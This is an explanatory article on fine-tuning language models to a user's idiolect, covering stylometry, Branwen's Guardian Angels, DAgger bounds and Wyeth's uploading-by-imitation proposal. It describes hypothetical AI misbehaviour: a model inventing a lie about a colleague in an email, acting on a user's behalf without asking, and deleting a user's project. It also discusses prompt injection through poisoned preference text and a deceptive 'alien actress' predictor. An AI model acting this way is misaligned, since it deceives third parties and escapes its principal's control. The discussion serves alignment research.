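# Fine-tuning language models to match a user's idiolect as a route to alignment

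## What an idiolect is and three ways a model can match one

An idiolect is one person's habitual way of using language, including their vocabulary, grammar, punctuation and phrasing. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have their own manner of writing. A developer can change it by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of text. If that text is one user's emails, notes or posts, the model can learn to write much as the user does. Some people hope that a model that picks up someone's habits of expression will also pick up some of the judgement behind them. Matching the idiolect would then be one route to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want without doing harm. The idea has no founding text or school of thought, but it appears in machine-learning research on personalised models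 and in a few essays proposing that an AI should emulate its user.

### From Bloch's definition to present usage

The linguist Bernard Bloch introduced the word "idiolect" in 1948. He defined it as "the totality of the possible utterances of one speaker at one time" when addressing one particular listener. He limited it to one period, which could be a moment or a year, because people's speech changes over their lives. People also talk differently to different listeners, and he specified a single listener so that each idiolect would contain only one style of speaking. By this definition, a person has many idiolects, such as one for a sister and another for a bank manager.

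In *Empirical Foundations for a Theory of Language Change*, Weinreich, Labov and Herzog thought even this was too simple, because two people in conversation do not keep to a single style. They traced the underlying idea to Hermann Paul, who argued in 1880 that there are as many languages as individuals.

The word is now used more loosely. *IDIOLEX* (Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a method for scoring how similarly two sentences are written, uses it to cover dialect, register and style. *Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) uses it more narrowly, distinguishing an idiolect, which grows out of a person's history with the language and stays fairly stable, from a style, which a writer can adopt, adjust or imitate. Philosophers use a stricter definition still, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Idiolects* (2004), under which facts about the individual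 alone must determine every property of the language, including what its words mean. For instance, most dictionaries define "livid" as bluish or pale, while most English speakers tend to think it means reddish. A model could match exactly how often someone writes "livid" and still take it to mean a different colour than that person does.

Maya, an invented illustrator in Leeds, calls the back of her car the boot because British people do. This is dialect, the variety of a language that a group shares. She writes to her bank in full sentences and to her friends in fragments, which is register, the variety that goes with a situation. Her emails mention gouache and page proofs because she draws for a living, and that is topic. Her idiolect is what remains, such as typing in lower case, putting a full stop after the greeting and opening bad news with "right, so".

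### How stylometry finds a writer

Most of the features that identify a writer are less noticeable than the full stop. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, had its breakthrough in 1963, when Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published their analysis of the Federalist Papers, some of which had disputed authors. They counted function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns, on the grounds that writers use them at fairly steady rates whatever the subject. *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis* (Nini, 2023) says that function words are still among the best evidence of authorship, along with very short runs of characters. Analysts also look at punctuation, sentence length and favourite constructions.

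The usual yardstick is Delta, which Burrows published in 2002. For each common word, the analyst takes its share of the text, subtracts the average share across a reference collection, and divides by the standard deviation. The result, z, is a measure of how unusual the writer's use of that word is. Delta is the average gap between two texts over N such words:

Δ(A, B) = (1/N) Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Nini illustrates Delta with two words. In text A, "the" makes up 7% of the words and "of" 4%; in text B, the shares are 3% and 10%. Suppose the average share is 2% for both words, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Each word's score is the number of standard deviations its share is above the average, so A scores 5 and 1, and B scores 1 and 4. The gaps between the texts' scores are 4 and 3, and Delta is their average, 3.5. Real analyses use hundreds or thousands of words, and a small Delta suggests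 that one person wrote both texts.

Evert and colleagues later discarded the size of each z-score and kept only whether a word's frequency was above, below or near the average. Every version of Delta then did almost as well as the best one. So a writer's signature is a pattern across many ordinary words, and a model that only adds "right, so" to its output has not learned to write like Maya.

Phrases can identify people too. *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness* (Coulthard, 2004) compared documents by their shared vocabulary and by the number and length of their shared phrases. Nini recounts that Wright traced the unremarkable phrase "a clean and redlined version" to one author in the Enron emails.

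Writers may differ in how often they use words like "was" and "to" because they favour different kinds of writing, such as narrative or exposition. *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis* (Grieve, 2023) compared 130 *Daily Telegraph* columns by William Hague with 130 by Charles Moore, two conservative commentators of similar age, class and education. Grieve reduced the rates of the 50 most common function words to a few summary scores. On the main score, 94.6% of Hague's columns fell on one side and 91.5% of Moore's on the other. A separate analysis of 66 grammatical features split the two men in nearly the same way, which suggests that the difference comes from how they write. Moore tells stories, using past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, while Hague expounds, using abstract nouns and many instances of "will" and "would".

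On this account, function words distinguish authors largely because authors use the same assignment for different purposes. The finding comes from only two columnists, but it is directly relevant to training a model on personal writing. If habits of wording partly reflect habits of purpose, then neither a statistician nor a model can fully separate style from content.

### How a language model comes by a style

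A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training on a vast body of text, much of it from the web, sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. The result is called a base model, and it continues text with more of the same kind, whether that is a recipe or a quarrel.

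Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, or a small set of added weights, to reduce its total error in predicting new text. The error for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. In an invented example, a general model might give a full stop after "hi tom" a probability of 0.05, for an error of 3.0. After training on Maya's emails, the probability might be 0.7 and the error 0.36.

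The training loss counts the words Maya used to turn down rush jobs in the same way as her clients' names and her full stops. It does not separate her style from her judgement. For that reason, one might hope that a model trained on her messages will learn her values along with her style, but one cannot assume it.

Most chatbots have been through a further round of training, called post-training, in which companies use example answers and human ratings to turn a base model into an assistant. The data favour helpful, polished, structured replies, and *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes this target style as far narrower than the range of writing on the web. To isolate the effect of post-training, the study compares continuations of similar length, written from the same opening by a person, a base model, and a post-trained model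 from the same family.

Other evidence fits this explanation. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares models with human writing on six dimensions of style. A base version of Llama 3.1 performed best overall in English, and davinci-002, an old base model, also did well on a dimension where most other models failed.

Post-training cannot explain all of the difference from human writing, though. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compares 13 models, including base models, with human writing on 24 features of style, and every model differed on at least 15. All 13 overused "However" at the start of a sentence, by 332% on average. Section headers rose by an average of 16,853%, but nearly all of that average comes from one model, OLMo-Instruct, at 209,675%. Em dashes fell to less than a fifth of the human rate, contrary to what critics of chatbot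 prose would expect. These results are compatible with the benchmark, because base models can be closer to human writing than post-trained models are and still not match it.

Chatbots also differ from one another in how they write. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) summarises the benchmark's results as showing no single "AI language", since each model differs from human writing in its own way. When Rudnicka and Juzek gave several models identical prompts about health misinformation, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 contractions per million words and GPT-5.4 Mini used about 1,200. A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot for Maya therefore has to replace that chatbot's particular habits with Maya's.

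### Writing as the user, writing to the user, and emulation

Suppose Maya's client Tom asks for drawings this Friday, although they had agreed on next Wednesday. She types to her model, "tom wants the drawings this friday not next weds. help". The model could help in three different ways.

A model could write as the user, drafting text that goes out under her name. For example, it offers Maya two draft emails to Tom. One reads "hi tom. friday's fine, but no colour on the last two." The other reads "hi tom. right, so friday won't work. weds as agreed?" She picks one and sends it.

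Editing an ordinary chatbot's draft by hand recovers part of a user's idiolect. In the experiment in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants' edits moved the drafts towards their own voices. Each person's edited text was closer to their own unaided writing than to anyone else's. But it was closer still to other people's edited drafts, because everyone had left much the same machine-like traits in place. Fine-tuning is an attempt to supply more of the idiolect from the start.

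The model could instead write to the user, answering Maya in her own style in a message Tom never sees: "right, so. friday means a late thursday. weds is what he signed up for. up to you." Kantharuban and colleagues illustrate their method with such a case, comparing a user's casual Argentinian Spanish with GPT-5.1's replies. Bloch's restriction to one listener becomes a practical difficulty here. Maya's old emails show how she writes to Tom, her bank and her sister, but not how she would like a machine to talk to her, and she may have no settled preference about that.

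In emulation, the model is meant to reproduce her judgements and choices as well as her wording. It infers from her past dealings that she would refuse, and writes to Tom without asking her: "hi tom. right, so friday won't work. weds as agreed?"

That is word for word the draft she might have picked herself. When the model writes as the user, Maya makes the decision and the model supplies the words, but under emulation the model does both. A draft in the wrong voice takes her a minute to fix, while a wrong decision could lose her the client. Of the three uses, emulation depends most on the model having picked up her values as well as her style.

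### Four things people call alignment

"Alignment" can mean any of the following when the subject is a personalised model:

- Resemblance of style: the text reads as if the user had written it. Kantharuban and colleagues use the word this way when they speak of stylistically aligning a model.
- Output the user prefers: given a choice, the user picks this text over the alternatives. The "aligned" models in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* come near this sense, except that the preferences belong to raters and not to the person at the keyboard.
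- Intent alignment: the model tries to do what its principal wants, the principal being the person on whose behalf it acts.
- Safety for other people: the output does not deceive or injure anybody else, whatever the principal wants.

An email can sound like its sender without doing what the sender wants. Suppose Maya wants to hold Tom to Wednesday without starting a quarrel or involving anyone else. Her model was rewarded in training only for resembling her writing, and her old emails are full of jokes about Priya, who shares her studio and has a reputation for losing things. The model drafts: "hi tom. right, so friday won't work. priya lost the scans again. weds?"

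Priya has lost nothing. The email succeeds on style, because Tom would never doubt that Maya wrote it. It fails on preference, because Maya would choose the plain refusal if she saw the two side by side. It also fails on safety for other people, because it deceives Tom and damages Priya's reputation with a client.

Intent alignment is harder to judge because it concerns what the model is trying to do, which one email cannot show. In this example, we know from the set-up that the model was producing likely text in Maya's style and that her wish to avoid a quarrel played no part. With a real model, an investigator would have to examine its behaviour over many cases, including ones where sounding like Maya would not serve her.

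The senses can also diverge in other cases. Suppose Maya would happily blame Priya and wants her model to do it for her. If the model sends the same email because it is trying to do what Maya wants, it now succeeds on style, preference and intent, but Priya is no better off.

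## Deciding what the match is for: the proposals and their arguments

### Why an average suits few people

Most machine-learning research on personalised models aims only to produce output the user prefers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines personalisation as fitting a model's output to one person's preferences in content and style. A model that drafts in lower case for Maya and in full sentences for her accountant would count as personalised.

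The argument for this starts from how post-training uses human ratings. Developers fit a single scoring model to many people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) imagines that 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. A chatbot trained to maximise this score will be direct nearly always, rather than 60% of the time, so the same 40% of people will keep getting the answer they like less. If people also split 60–40 on formality and on length, and the three preferences were unrelated, only about 22% would be in the majority on all three.

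*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that the same averaging replaces users' own tone and formality with a generic assistant style. Averaging is probably only part of the cause, since base models' writing also differs from human writing. But it explains why more ratings from more people would not make a chatbot sound like Maya.

Gârbacea would keep the safety rules the same for everyone and fit the rest to the individual. Under that arrangement, Maya can still check each draft and reject a bad one. Three essays go further and treat the model's resemblance to its user as a reason to trust it with work the user will not check closely.

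### A guardian angel that keeps learning

*Guardian Angels* (2026), by the essayist Gwern Branwen, proposes that each person should have a "digital twin", a model that emulates their personality, values and preferences. Branwen wants the twin to make its user a hundred times more productive, which for him would mean one to three publishable pieces a day. He also wants it to protect its user. His great-aunt gets so many scam calls that she no longer trusts herself with the phone, so her daughter screens every caller. Branwen expects most people to need similar screening soon, because AI will make scams much harder to spot.

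He argues that you could trust the twin because it would have your aims, while others who act on your behalf usually have their own. It would learn your aims from your emails, chat logs and notes, and keep learning through dynamic evaluation, an old technique for training a model while it is in use.

An ordinary chatbot's weights stay frozen after release, so a correction that Maya makes on Monday may be gone by Tuesday. Under dynamic evaluation, each new stretch of Maya's text serves first as a test of the model's predictions and then as a tiny round of fine-tuning, which changes the weights W to reduce the error L:

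W ← W − η∇L

Here ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. After each message, Maya's habits become slightly more probable.

*Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) found moderate gains over strong models of the time. In *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024) ran a model through 100 old books placed end to end. The frozen model's average error was 2.26 per token. Continual updating lowered it to 2.23, and also resetting the weights at the start of each book lowered it to 2.20. The reset helped because a model that had just adapted to one book often did worse at the start of the next. Similarly, a twin that had just adapted to Maya's messages to her sister might write a worse letter to her bank.

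Rannen-Triki and colleagues expected updated weights to hold style and topic well, and the text in front of the model to be better for details. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tested something close to this on current open models, making one small update after every 128 tokens. The updates reduced the error over a book by 5–8% on three models of the standard design, but by less than 1% on two models of a newer hybrid design, apparently because part of the hybrid network already adapts as it reads. The updates did not improve recall. On one test of finding details in a document, a 27-billion-parameter model scored 87% with the whole document in view and 40% with only the end in view, or 38% if its weights had first been updated on the whole document.

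So the technique is better for teaching a model an idiolect than for teaching it facts. A twin could learn Maya's use of full stops this way, but it would still need the email in which Tom agreed to Wednesday.

One of Saka's experiments comes close to testing values, though none tests them directly. The model had to sort cases by a hidden rule, with a score of 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect sorting. Training it on the sentence that stated the rule left its score at 0.50, even though it could recite the sentence perfectly. Training it to reproduce the judgements it had made with the rule in its prompt raised the score to 0.83, compared with 0.84 when the rule was in the prompt. If the same holds for people, a twin would learn more from Maya's decisions than from her statements of principle. Branwen anticipates part of this problem. He expects a model trained only on raw text to memorise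 it without connecting the pieces, so he would have the model write paraphrases, questions and commentary about its principal's archive and then train on those too.

#### Asking the principal

Branwen thinks daily life is too predictable for its records to reveal much about a person's deeper preferences, so the twin should also ask questions. He suggests running several separately trained copies of the model and asking the principal about anything the copies disagree on.

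The value of a question depends on how far its answer narrows the possibilities. Suppose there are four equally likely reasons why Maya refuses rush jobs: the stress, the fee, her weekends or her distrust of the client. A yes-or-no question that separates two of the reasons from the other two gives one bit of information. One that singles out one reason gives 0.81 bits on average, and one she would answer the same way whatever her reason gives none. Saka tried choosing questions this way in a game with 24 possible rules about triples of numbers. With a 4-billion-parameter model interpreting the answers, it took 9.6 turns on average to find the rule with the best-chosen questions and 13.8 with random ones.

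Branwen guesses that the main differences between people's personalities and moral values might amount to only kilobits of information. Collecting one kilobit would take most of a year at three questions a day and one bit per answer, though an answer in Maya's own words could carry far more.

The harder problem is that people contradict themselves. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) find a user's favourite among a fixed pool of responses in few comparisons, partly by treating the user's choices as perfectly consistent. A commenter in the online discussion of *Guardian Angels* asks what a twin should do for someone addicted to sports betting. She might ask it to find her better odds one day and to help her stop on another. Asking her more questions would not settle what the twin should do until someone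 decided which of her answers should count.

#### Hostile prompts, cost and the limits Branwen sets

Chatbots are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model treats hostile text in an email or web page as an instruction. Branwen attributes this weakness to the assistant's role. An assistant serves whoever is asking, so almost any instruction could be legitimate for somebody. A twin of Maya would have no reason to send her passwords to a stranger, and would respond to the request as she would to a phishing email.

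He presents this as speculation and reports no test of it. A good reply in the same comment thread is that attackers would adapt their methods to the new character. They might stop giving orders and send text that poses as new information about Maya's preferences. Dynamic evaluation could make such an attack last, because the model might train on the hostile text. Branwen also expects people to lose the ability to spot scams unaided, in which case a faithful copy of Maya would fall for the same scams she would.

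The twin would be expensive. Computing an update takes about twice as much work as making a prediction, so Branwen estimates that dynamic evaluation needs more than three times the computation of ordinary use. He estimates more than six times for three models running together, although tripling his first figure would give nine. Saka's lighter version, which updates a small part of the network, took only 1.34 to 1.49 times as long as the frozen model. Branwen tells designers to aim for a system that costs over $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices, and to start with customers such as chief executives and researchers.

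He has founded a company, Guardian Angel Intelligence, to pursue the idea, so he has a financial interest in it. In the summer of 2026 he was exploring a prototype, an existing model of under 100 billion parameters trained on about a gigabyte of his own writing. The essay describes the plan for the prototype but reports no results.

Branwen does not think guardian angels would solve alignment in general. He writes that they might handle more than 99% of a person's affairs unsupervised but could not oversee millions of superintelligent systems. He also sets aside the problem of keeping an AI's values stable forever, since a twin's values need only stay close to its principal's for one lifetime.

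Even within those limits, one commenter doubts that a copy of someone's values would be that person's ally. If Maya wants to be the best-known illustrator in Leeds, a twin that copied that desire exactly might want the title for itself. The commenter also objects to Branwen's promise that the twin will produce what its principal would, but "with higher quality", because a method for making a copy of a person smarter without corrupting its values would be most of a solution to alignment.

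### What the imitation bounds promise

Branwen is more confident about the copying itself. He writes that the problem of imitating one person with frequent check-ins has good solutions, and he cites DAgger, an algorithm from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010). They studied learners that copy an expert over many steps, for example in steering a car in a racing game.

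Plain imitation trains the learner on situations that the expert got into. Suppose that the learner departs from the expert's choice in a fraction ε of those situations, and that a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The learner's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

T²ε

With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, this comes to 100² × 0.01 = 100. The total loss over 100 steps cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the guarantee adds no information.

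The square appears because one mistake can lead to others. Suppose Maya's model offers Tom a free drawing, which she has never done for anyone. Her old emails contain no conversation that continues from there, so the next reply is a guess, and a bad guess takes the exchange further from anything she has written. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which each output becomes the learner's next input, so a mistake persists until another one cancels it. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, their formula gives about 29 mistakes, compared with one if mistakes had no effect on later steps.

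DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, lets the learner act and then asks the expert what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. Those answers join the training data, the learner trains again on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. If the learner ends with an error rate of ε in the situations that it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most

uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When a mistake costs 1 and the expert can recover at once, the bound is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. When putting a mistake right costs 10, it is 10. If a single mistake can ruin the whole task, u is 100 and the bound is 100 again, no better than plain imitation. A clumsy greeting to Tom is the cheap kind of mistake, and an email that loses him as a client is the ruinous kind.

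The proof that DAgger finds such a learner requires several further assumptions. The expert must label every situation the learner visits, and some policy available to the learner must do well across all those situations. The training method must also be "no-regret", meaning that its average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. The proof guarantees this by assuming a mathematically convenient kind of loss, which neural networks do not have. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT, and the final bound also includes a small constant.

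The labelling requirement is poorly suited to a guardian angel. At every step of every practice conversation, Maya would have to supply what she would have written, which is more work than writing her own emails. Branwen wants the number of questions to fall to a few a day, and the DAgger bound does not cover a learner that receives so few answers.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, made the method work for language models that repair software. Their 8-billion-parameter model solved 29.8% of the problems in a standard test, 3.6 percentage points more than with the best rival training method. But their expert was a larger model, which could label every turn because it doesn't tire. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) adds that in long tasks many actions prove right or wrong only later, so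 even a willing expert may label them badly. DAgger also trains on repeated runs, while Maya's dealings with Tom happen once. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives error bounds for a learner whose environment never resets, which is closer to her position.

Later theory also weakens the contrast between the two formulas. Language models are trained with the loss −log p. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, with this loss, plain imitation can fall short of the expert by an amount that grows only in proportion to T. In that setting, consulting the expert brings no improvement without further assumptions. The result requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation and a model that can represent the expert exactly, which no one can assume when the expert is a person. When the model cannot represent the expert,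 *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that the error of next-token prediction, relative to the best the model could do, can grow with the length of the task. Whether consulting the expert would avoid this is an open question.

The bounds do favour emulation in one respect. They hold for any way of scoring outcomes, including by Maya's own values, so a learner that acts as she would must serve those values about as well as she does, without anyone having to write them down. But the bounds only limit how much worse than Maya the learner can be, so they don't support the claim of "higher quality".

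### Predicting what the user would have written

*LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* tries to say what "better than the user, but still the user" could mean. An amplifier, in this proposal, predicts what its user would have produced with more time, energy or money. Asked for an essay on the American Civil War, it would predict the essay that this user would write after several hours of research. The essay presents this as a series of four imagined situations, with a piece of fiction as the example:

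1. The user works alone for a few hours and writes an amateur short story.
2. The user has far more time, perhaps a year.
3. The user also has money and can hire help. A thousand dollars might buy a writing class and an editor, and a million could pay for a film crew.
4. A helpful, harmless and honest assistant does all the work for nothing.

Maya does write things alone in a few hours, so a developer can compare the model's prediction with what she wrote. Autocomplete does the same kind of prediction over a few seconds, and it would only "turn rogue", as the essay puts it, if its user were about to type something rogue. But the model can then do no more than match Maya. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about pure imitation, and suggests that predicting people who don't exist yet but plausibly could might make a model somewhat more capable.

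It is unclear what the correct prediction would be for someone with a year to write one email to a manager, because nobody spends that long on one. One technique approximates the extra time by training a model to imitate a person who works briefly and can consult copies of that same model, and then repeating the process. The person in the resulting simulation repeatedly loses their memory and hands work to copies of themselves, so the model has to predict how someone would behave in strange conditions.

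Spending money involves other people, such as a film crew, who have their own aims and some of whom might deceive the person paying them. To predict accurately, the model must learn to simulate that behaviour. In the last situation, the free assistant is known mainly for having been helpful so far. It might stay loyal or turn on its user later, and no fact about the world makes either prediction wrong. The essay regards today's chatbots as this extreme case.

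The ordering is persuasive as an account of what a developer could check but weaker as an account of safety, because an agent can correctly predict what someone would do and still be wrong to do it for them. A commenter on Guardian Angels gives the example of an agent that deletes a user's unfinished project because it correctly predicts that the user would never have finished it.

The essay also warns that reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximise a reward, pulls it away from prediction. Its author guesses that a model that began as a simple predictor of its user would need more of this training before it started cheating, but no experiment supports this. The author did try the idea as a writing aid, prompting Claude Opus 4 with some past posts and bullet points and using a trick to suppress its assistant manner. The resulting draft of the essay needed significant edits and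 some new passages, but it sounded more like the author than earlier attempts and saved time. The trial involved no fine-tuning, and it tested style and convenience but did not test safety.

### Uploading by imitation

Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* starts from a thought experiment in which someone scans his brain and runs the copy on a computer, much faster than the original. Wyeth believes the copy would still care about his family, about unsolved problems in mathematics and about him. If so, a more intelligent agent can be closely aligned with a less intelligent one, at least for some people.

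He then suggests that this may be nearly the only way to do it, because an AI would need a model of someone detailed enough to amount to an emulation in order to serve that person well across many different tasks. Wyeth does not believe in "human values" that all people share, and argues only for what he calls single-to-single alignment, between one AI and one person. Since nobody can yet scan a brain in enough detail, he would train a system to imitate one person's actions until it had, in effect, learned a model of that person.

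Wyeth discusses everyday counterexamples, such as parents who care about their children and friends who care about each other without being copies. He answers that parents partly shape their children's values to match their own, and that close friends have detailed mental models of each other. This shows that understanding helps, but it falls well short of showing that only a copy would do. Commenters also doubt that the copy would stay aligned. People's values change over ten years, so a copy that lived through ten years in a week might change within that week. Wyeth agrees that a copy would tend to drift, and says that it would have to keep studying the original.

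#### The alien actress

Wyeth takes the most serious objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and accepts it. A system trained to predict a person might become something cleverer that plays the part, like an alien actress, rather than a simulation of that person.

This is because predicting is harder than imitating. A program can produce one email that Maya might write by running a simulation of her once. It might have to run the simulation many thousands of times and count the results to work out that she would blame Priya in one email out of a thousand. Training scores the model on −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the words she actually wrote, so the model has to estimate probabilities. Training therefore favours a system with more ability than a simple simulation of Maya. Such a system could match her perfectly in familiar situations and behave completely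 differently from her in a new one.

Wyeth replies that the gap disappears when the person's next action is certain. If the model's input includes everything that determines Maya's choice, the probability is 0 or 1, and one run of the simulation gives the answer. So he would give the model recordings of her brain activity and other bodily measurements along with the record of her actions. A recording from the moment of choice would let the model get her decision from it without learning how she reached it, so the training would gradually move to older recordings.

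This reply is coherent, but it depends on data that almost nobody has. Maya's emails don't record how she slept or what Tom said on the phone, and her next sentence is far from certain given the emails alone. Wyeth thinks the biggest obstacle is a related one, which is that the inputs must account for the outside world so fully that the model has to predict only the person. Otherwise it will also learn to predict Tom and anything else that affects what Maya does.

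#### Starting from scratch

Wyeth also warns against using this training method on "a huge foundation model", the kind of large general-purpose model behind today's chatbots. He wants the imitation trained from scratch so that, even if the other precautions fail, it will probably not start out much smarter than the person it copies. When a commenter described using long prompts to build approximate copies of people, Wyeth replied that fine-tuning a foundation model was unlikely to produce an emulation that behaves properly in new situations, and that prompting would be worse.

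Wyeth's argument for emulation is also an argument against Branwen's Guardian Angels proposal, which starts from an existing large model. Branwen needs such a model because it already has the knowledge to be useful and can learn a new person from relatively little text. Wyeth accepts that his route would produce weaker systems for the same computing power, and that developers who ignored his advice would probably get ahead. He hopes for a pause in more dangerous kinds of AI development. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on a user's idiolect today is siding with Branwen, whether or not they have considered Wyeth's argument.

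### The premise the proposals share

All three proposals assume that predicting a person's words well requires a model of what the person is trying to achieve. Branwen comes closest to stating this when he writes that understanding the principal's preferences and values is useful for next-token prediction. The amplifier proposal relies on the same assumption to work out what Maya would write if she had a year to spare, and Wyeth relies on it for his emulation to act as she would in situations she has never faced.

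The assumption is plausible because people's aims affect their words. After "hi tom. right, so friday", Maya might write "works" or "won't". Suppose she writes "won't", and a model with no information about her aims gave that word a probability of 0.5, for an error of 0.69. A model that has learned that she holds clients to agreed dates might give it 0.9, for an error of 0.11. Training favors the second model because its error is about 0.59 lower.

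It rewards style much more. If the email has 40 tokens, and learning Maya's style lowers the loss by 0.2 on each of the other 39, roughly what Saka measured on books, the total reduction is 7.8, about thirteen times the reward for getting her decision right. Apart from Saka's, these figures are invented, and a person's aims affect more than one word in an email. But the example shows how a model could learn to predict Maya's writing well while learning little about what she wants.

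The model could also get the decision right for the wrong reason. If Maya has refused nine rush jobs out of ten, a model can give "won't" a probability of 0.9 from that count alone. Predicting from her habit gives the same answer as predicting from her aim until Tom writes that he needs the drawings on Friday for his father's funeral. Maya would say yes at once, but her old emails may contain no similar request.

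## Training a model directly on one person's writing

The quickest way to make a chatbot write like a particular person is to paste samples of their writing into the prompt. Sawant (2026), in *PersonalBench*, tried this and two more elaborate kinds of prompt on 50 bloggers, then scored the results with a program trained to recognise authors. Two sets of posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, and posts by two different bloggers had 0.626. The imitations scored only 0.494 to 0.508 against their targets, which is lower than another blogger's posts would score on average and barely above the 0.484 that the model got with no samples. Sawant suggests that closing the gap will probably take training, but did not test a trained model.

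Training takes more preparation. Someone has to collect samples, separate the different kinds of writing, remove other people's words, set some text aside for testing, turn the rest into input-output pairs, train the model and check its output for copying.

### Preparing the samples

Researchers have used very different amounts of text. Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues built an email assistant from 150 to 742 emails per person (*Panza*, 2024). Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon bought the complete works of 30 living authors and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author (*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, 2025).

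Registers need separating because a single model is trained to fit all of them. Suppose 70% of Maya's emails open with "hi" and the other 30%, mostly to her bank and her accountant, open with "Dear". A model that cannot tell which kind of email it is writing minimizes its loss by giving "hi" a probability of 0.7 every time, so most of its emails to the bank will open with "hi". To avoid this, Maya could label each training example with its recipient or purpose, or train a separate model for each register.

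*Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) reports a severe version of this problem. Models that were each trained on a single user's writing fitted that user's past style so closely that they didn't follow instructions to write differently, and the study excluded them from its tests of such instructions. An average score over all of Maya's writing could hide this fault. She would see it if she asked the model to write the same message to Tom, her sister and her bank, and compared each draft with her real emails to that recipient.

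Removing other people's words from the training data is difficult. Sent emails often include the message they answer, so an uncleaned archive would also train Maya's model to write like Tom. Emails that she edited from AI drafts should also be removed, but she may not recognise them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, participants often thought their edited drafts represented their own style, although the drafts still had measurable traces of the chatbot's style. It would be safer to sort the emails by whether she used AI than by whether they sound like her.

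Testing the model requires some writing that it wasn't trained on. Nicolicioiu and colleagues held out 20% of each person's emails. A random split can still make the test too easy. If Maya sent nearly the same refusal to three clients and two of those emails end up in training, the model can do well on the third from memory.

### Turning finished text into pairs

The form of the training examples affects how a model responds to requests. Willison (2023) describes how Ross Lazerowitz spent $83.20 training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 140,000 of his Slack messages. When Lazerowitz asked the model for a 500-word blog post, it replied, "Sure, I shall work on that in the morning". It had learned to respond to an instruction as a busy colleague would. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) also describes training on a narrow set of text, with no general data mixed in, as an established cause of damage to instruction-following.

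Training a writing assistant requires examples that pair a request with text that fulfils it. Maya has the finished emails but no requests to go with them. Nicolicioiu and colleagues solved this with reverse instructions, in which a language model reads each email and writes a request for it. From "hi tom. right, so friday won't work. weds as agreed?", it might produce "Write an email to Tom saying that Friday isn't possible and asking him to keep to Wednesday." The assistant then learns to produce the email from the request. One model trained this way kept over 98% of its original score on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Chakrabarty and colleagues used the same method on books. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one.

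In training, the request should describe the content without revealing the style, because otherwise the model could copy the style from the request instead of learning it. When Sawant used the first sentence of a blogger's real post as the prompt, a judging model accepted half of the posts written without personalisation as possibly the blogger's own, compared with 22% when the prompt was a neutral summary.

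A reverse instruction also includes the user's decision. The request above states that Maya is refusing Friday, so the model learns how she refuses but is not trained to predict when she will. This is fine for a model that writes as the user, because Maya makes the decision herself. To train a model to emulate her, a developer would need to use Tom's email as the input and her reply as the output. The loss would then cover her choice between "works" and "won't" as well as her full stops. Two models trained on the same emails could therefore sound equally like Maya even if only one was trained on her judgement.

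Another way to make training pairs suits people who draft with AI and want the result in their own voice. In *Small Is Enough*, Chakravorty (2026) had language models paraphrase one scientist's paragraphs, then trained other models to turn the paraphrases back into the originals.

### What the training changes

Adjusting every weight in a model takes a lot of memory. Nicolicioiu and colleagues put it at more than 60 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights, which is more than an ordinary computer has. Most personal models are instead trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter.

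Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of weights, or matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here A and B are the new matrices, r is the rank, and α controls the strength of the change. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) defines A with r rows and one column per input, and B with one row per output and r columns.

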